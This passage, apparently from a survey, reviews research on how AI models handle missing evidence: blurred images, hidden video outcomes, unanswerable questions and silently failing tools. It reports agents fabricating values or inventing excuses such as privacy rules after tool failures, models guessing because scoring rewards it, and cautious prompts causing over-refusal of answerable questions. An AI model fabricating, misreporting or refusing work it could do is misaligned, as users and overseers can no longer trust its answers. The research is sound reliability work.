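A model can also become less reliable without becoming less accurate. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 kinds of image damage. They measured the gap between each model's confidence and 1 when its answer was right, or 0 when it was wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence has a gap of 0.1. If blur lowers the confidence to 40% without changing the answer, the gap grows to 0.6 but the accuracy score stays the same.

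Sui and colleagues found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Accuracy can rise because damage may correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and blur spoils 10 of those answers but corrects 12 others. Its accuracy rises to 52%, although it has lost a fifth of the answers it had right. The researchers chose their questions partly because small models changed their answers when the images were damaged, so the test shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

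### When the evidence is hidden

Fog degrades a whole image, but evidence can also be missing from a clear one. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of questions about simulated videos of moving objects. Only one question in each pair can be answered. In some pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome. In others, the video stops while dice are still tumbling or a ball is still bouncing between pegs. The remaining pairs use the same full video but change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that does not appear.

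The score rewards a model only if it answers the answerable questions and declines the others:

score = A × max(0, U − F)

A is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, U is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and F is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A model with A = 0.70, U = 0.40 and F = 0.02 scores 0.27. A model that always or never declines scores 0.

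The test covered sixteen models, including commercial ones from Google and OpenAI. When the models were given no instruction about declining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.292, and declined about half of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5 Pro answered 72% of the answerable questions correctly, but declined only 18% of the unanswerable ones and scored 0.126.

Instructing the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made a large difference. With this instruction, GPT-5 Pro declined 64% of the unanswerable questions and fewer than 2% of the answerable ones. The best score rose to 0.568, achieved by a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

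The models were about four times as good at detecting a flaw in the question as at detecting missing evidence in the video. For example, GPT-5 Pro declined 24% of the questions with a false premise but only 0.4% of those about videos that stopped too early. Models that did not decline usually made up evidence. In a sample of unsupported answers from six models, 87% to 99% described things the videos did not show.

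Longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more unanswerable questions when it reasoned before answering. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the version without reasoning, although its reasoning expressed doubt in about a quarter of the unsupported answers that the researchers examined. The final answers left out this doubt, so software that read only the final answers would not detect it.

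### The gap between hidden states and answers

Pramono and colleagues also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable cases using the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B. To check that the probe had not just learned to recognise a wall, they trained it on one kind of missing evidence and tested it on another. The AUROC reached 0.91.

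That was the best of twelve combinations of training and test data. The lowest was 0.57, and the average was about 0.79. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best of the model's 37 layers for each combination, so the reported results are somewhat better than a probe would achieve in practice.

The probe did almost as well when Pramono and colleagues kept only the unanswerable cases in which the model had given an unsupported answer, along with their answerable counterparts. Two models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether the evidence is sufficient but often fail to express it.

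The fog test supports the same conclusion. Models with a token confidence of about 80% on an unreadable image nearly always chose "too unclear" when they had the option, so the network must have encoded the loss of visibility somewhere. But distinguishing a walled-off scene from an open one is much easier for a probe than judging how much detail smoke has removed, and nobody has shown that such a probe would work for smoke.

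### Making a model decline

If hidden states contain the information, engineers might be able to get the model to use it by changing those states, a technique known as activation steering. Pramono and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable cases and added it to a layer of Qwen3-VL-8B while the model wrote its answer. With the ordinary prompt, steering raised the share of answerable questions the model declined from 0% to 1%. When the prompt also invited the model to decline, steering raised that share from 11% to 54%.

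This shows that the signal can cause a model to decline, but it is not useful as a safeguard in this form, because the model should have answered those questions. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to make the change more selective. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified features that were active when the model LLaVA-1.6 correctly declined, and strengthened them mainly when they were already active. They also weakened features associated with answering.

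The researchers tested this on questions about images, some of which had no valid answer.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to decline | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Rejecting answers the model rates as probably wrong | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Steering did only slightly better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether its answer was right and rejecting the answer if it probably wasn't. On a different set of questions, whose options didn't include the correct answer, rejecting answers with low token probability did better than steering.

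The instruction to decline nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer, although a similar instruction did GPT-5 Pro almost no harm. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found a cost in between for three other small models. They told the models to be cautious and to decline if the answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. On a standard set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B went from declining none to declining 32%, and Phi-3-Vision went from 7% to 44%. (The paper labels these figures as percentages but prints them as fractions. Its text describes a substantial increase, so they are probably fractions.)

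The model had answered many of the declined questions correctly without the instruction. The images still influenced its computations when it declined, and suppressing the part of the hidden states associated with refusal restored the answers. A cautious prompt can therefore make a model withhold answers it had good evidence for. Engineers should measure the prompt's effect on readable images as well as unreadable ones, as they would for any monitor that can raise false alarms.

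A second source of information may not help much either. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models a text document with each image. With clear images and correct documents, the models were right 92% to 94% of the time. Their average accuracy was 41% to 60% across tests with blurred or cropped images, misleading documents, or both.

When a document contradicted the image, the models changed 35% to 71% of the answers they had previously got right. A robot that combined a smoky image with an outdated building plan could have the same problem. Comparing answers with and without the document helped catch misleading text, but relying on the image instead failed when the image was heavily degraded.

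### What the results show about larger models

The strongest models make few mistakes on simple questions about clear images. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

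Occasional errors would explain much of that drop, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The types of error are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Models fall further behind people on harder visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) consists of 85 puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have come out since then and may score higher. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also reports that models are consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

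None of these three tests measures how models perform in smoke or fog, because their difficulty comes from the task rather than from a lack of light or contrast. They also don't score whether a model recognises its own errors. They therefore don't show whether the results for small models in fog also hold for the strongest models.

Some of these findings must carry over to larger models because of physics. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, an object 5 metres away keeps about 0.004% of its contrast, far less than the difference between two neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image, so no model of any size can identify it from that image. At 7.8 metres, the same object keeps about 8% of its contrast, so a better model could well identify things that the small ones missed, and its accuracy would then collapse in thicker fog than theirs did.

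Whether its confidence would collapse too is an open question. In Ferdous's comparison, the larger model had much better token probabilities, but its stated confidence improved only slightly. In the fog test, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was the only one of the four overconfident models whose stated confidence clearly fell with visibility, from 95% to 61%, but its token confidence was still 84%. The two studies used different model families and measures, and neither tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters. *TRAPSBench* included large commercial models, which rarely declined to answer unless instructed to, but they were older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

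Small models matter in their own right because a robot deep inside a building may have no connection to a large model in a data centre. It may have to rely on a model that fits on its own computer, probably in compressed form.

For such robots, Ferdous suggests checking the image before the model receives it, as do Fauzan and Surya. For example, if a model's accuracy in the fog test falls halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 metres, and the robot estimates from its camera or lidar that visibility is 8 metres, the software can skip the question and report that the view is blocked. The software should start skipping questions at a visibility well above 12 metres, since a quarter of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers were already wrong at 15.6 metres. Fauzan and Surya have not tested such a check, and it would work only as well as the robot's visibility estimate.

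## Language models and agents with missing or broken evidence

A language model can also lack the evidence it needs. A question may have no answer, the training data may not have covered the subject, or a database may return half the rows it should. The model can still produce a fluent and confident answer, much as small vision-language models did when researchers showed them a grey image. Some gaps are easier to spot in text. On TRAPSBench, models declined questions with flawed wording far more often than questions about videos in which the evidence was hidden.

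### Confidence and declining in text

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model then estimated its chance of resolving each one. It resolved 10.3% of them, a remarkable result for open research problems, but its estimates averaged 61.7%, about six times the actual rate.

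The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between the two averages, so the model must have been overconfident at nearly every level of stated confidence. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), was 0.351. Lower is better, and giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have scored 0.092. The selection of problems probably exaggerates the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest tends to pick ones it has overrated.

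*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly reporting low confidence. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and more reasoning effort generally helped.

Extra reasoning seems to make models worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training a model to reason made it 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. A careful prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

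The models may still detect internally that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the hidden states that tracks whether the answer is right and another that controls the stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the stated confidence barely reflected the internal signal of correctness. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

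Rewarding calibration alone can reduce accuracy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), one model answered 9.3% of questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.506. After training with log loss, which severely penalizes confident errors, its ECE fell to 0.005 and its accuracy fell to zero. A model that is always wrong is nearly perfectly calibrated if it always reports almost no confidence.

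### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, partly blame hallucinations on how developers score models. Most of the popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and would be right a quarter of the time if they guessed on the other 40. A model that guesses gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while one that declines to answer those 40 gets 60 right and none wrong.

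| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

If the penalty is L and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore pays only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a model's expected score. With a penalty of 1, the model should be more than 50% sure before answering, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75% sure. The rule for stopping a robot has the same form, and its 2% limit on the risk of a crash corresponds to a penalty of 49.

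On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They also tested a safeguard in which four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

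Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of these errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to scoring. Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

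The strongest objection to better scoring is that it can't help a model that has no way to detect missing evidence. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that such a model would only learn to imitate declining when a question is worded like its training examples. The studies of hidden states count against the broad version of this claim, since some models carry a usable signal that evidence is missing. But those studies mostly concern questions that a careful reader could recognise as unanswerable. If a tool silently drops half the rows of a table, the model may receive text with no sign of the loss, and then no scoring rule would help.

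*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that four widely used tests give no credit for declining to answer, but argues that changing how they are scored affects training only where developers also train on those tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the argument but points out that it does not separate lack of knowledge from the incentive to guess. Its experiment therefore compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

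Giving models access to search does not remove the incentive to guess either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, explains that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### When a tool fails quietly

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or a web request, and use the results to decide what to do next. Tools, like sensors, can fail loudly or silently. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault at a time into the tools of six models as they worked through 24 multi-step tasks. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message. The fourth returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

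The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of cases where the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of cases where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked. If the same false alarm rate applied to the faulty results, the agents detected about 88% of the errors but only about 44% of the wrong values.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured what a model tells the user after a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool result unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the result didn't support, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a privacy rule.

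| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error or timeout, with the status "error" | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, with the status "ok" | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters, with the status "ok" | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information, with the status "ok" | 18.6% |
| The wrong fields, with the status "ok" | 14.0% |
| Nothing, with the status "ok" | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value, with the status "ok" | 3.5% |

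Across all the conditions they tested, only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

The low figure for cut-off text is misleading on its own. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), partial data was the most dangerous fault, and agents that received it asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. The results probably differ because the gap was visible in Sethi's test, where the tool cut the text off before the requested value. Kaynar's tool returned only some of the rows that an agent had to add up. One agent saw nothing wrong in the rows it received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

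Kaynar and colleagues found that the agents rarely checked. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Instructing them never to invent a value reduced the rate of wrong assertions across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data.

In this test, removing written reasoning raised the share of wrong assertions from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models reported tool faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. The two results don't conflict, because Kaynar's team removed the reasoning step from the same agents, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained models.

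Some agents receive clear evidence of a problem and still continue. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to decline emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. Contradictory evidence was the hardest category, where models got both tasks right in an average of 28% of pairs.

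Newer models have since surpassed those used in these experiments, and most of the faults were artificial. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) found silent failures in real biomedical tools, most often missing data or fields, but presents them as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such failures are.

### A check on the input

The closest counterpart to a smoke monitor is a filter that inspects an image before a vision-language model receives it. In *Edges Before Embeddings*, Tran Thanh (2026) built a small neural network that sorts images into sharp, blurred and uncertain. It receives an edge map along with the colours, because blur weakens edges. One pass takes about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core. Averaging the results at five image sizes takes about 35 milliseconds and gives an F1 score of 0.98. In that mode the filter caught 96.3% of the blurred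 images, and 99.8% of the images it labelled blurred really were. These figures leave out the images it marked as uncertain.

The evidence comes from one collection of motion-blurred images and one training run, and Tran Thanh did not measure the filter's calibration. An image counts as uncertain only if the filter's confidence is between 50% and 60%, a narrow range, because confidence can't fall below 50% with two possible labels. The filter learned only from motion blur, so smoke could lead it to give a wrong label with high confidence. The scores measure how well the filter sorts images, not how many wrong answers it prevents.

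A robot can skip an image if visibility is below 12 metres, but a text question has no similar quantity to measure. A question about an obscure person's birthday is as clear as one about a famous person's. In Kalai's theory, the number of times a fact appears in the training data plays a role a little like visibility, but users can't look that number up for each question, and it wouldn't show that a question has no answer.

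Tool results are easier to check because they often follow rules, such as a price always being positive or one date never being later than another. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) learned such rules from fault-free runs, much as one-class monitors learn from healthy scans. Their monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good results. If 1% of results were faulty, about 37% of its alarms would be correct, which is good for a monitor of rare faults. But on faults drawn from a published list of real incidents, detection outside the learned rules fell to 46%. A wrong price that is still positive, for example, would pass the price rule.

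### An age check

A few lines of code could check the date of a record before an agent uses it, much as the tunnel robot checked the age of its last lidar scan. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents were asked for India's current population and received a 2011 census figure. Three presented it as current, and the other two read the year in the data and gave the latest figure.

There is little direct evidence of how well checking the age of evidence works in agents. The right age limit also depends on the question. A 2011 census is out of date for today's population but ideal for a question about 2011. A single limit can suit a robot's lidar because the lidar always serves the same purpose.

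Old data can also carry a recent date, which no age limit would catch. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a database that has accepted a change but briefly continues to return the old value. An agent that checks its change during that time gets old data in a response only milliseconds old. Repeating the query after a delay would help. A version number that increases with every change would also help, because the agent could see that the record it received had not yet been updated.

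### An independent second source

Engineers can use a second language model to check the first. In Kaynar's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervised weaker agents, and program code checked whether the numbers in their answers appeared in the tool results or followed from them. Correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong assertions fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The code was important, because an early version that only asked the second model whether an answer was invented rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Even the final version reduced wrong assertions on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervisor started only after an error message, so it never stepped in during 224 of those 324 runs. When it did check, it had the same incomplete data as the agent, like a second lidar in the same smoke, and the agent's total matched the rows that the tool had returned.

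A model from another company would read the same incomplete table, so switching models wouldn't solve this. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes about the world. Asking one model twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, catches answers that vary but misses errors that the model repeats.

Many tasks have no independent source to check against, such as another database or a count of the rows that should exist. Even where one exists, the agent may not handle a disagreement properly, as the low scores on contradictory evidence show. It is probably safer for ordinary code to compare the two values and pass any mismatch to a person.

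### A graded fallback

Like a robot, an agent has options short of stopping. It can retry a tool, switch to another, give a partial answer or ask the user. The simplest change is to give the model an explicit way to decline. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and software can read the line. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have passed, and the test did not measure how often the model would reject usable results.

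Retrying helps with temporary faults. In Kaynar's test, these cleared on half of all retries, so three attempts would succeed about 88% of the time, but persistent faults never cleared. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an add-on for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times. It also warns that blind retries can duplicate an action, so an agent might pay a bill twice. Automatic retries start only when a tool reports a failure, so a plausible wrong value doesn't trigger them.

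When a result looks suspicious, Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor adds a note that warns the agent and lists other tools it could try. Across four models, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The warning without the list gave no measurable gain. Most tasks still failed even with the full notes, and the notes had no measurable net benefit in another set of simulated apps.

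Agents also have to keep their fallbacks available. In *AgentAbstain*, some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the new booking first would have kept a safe option open, like the landing sites in the drone simulations. The models showed little extra caution before irreversible steps. They declined correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, so software outside the model probably has to enforce the order of the steps.
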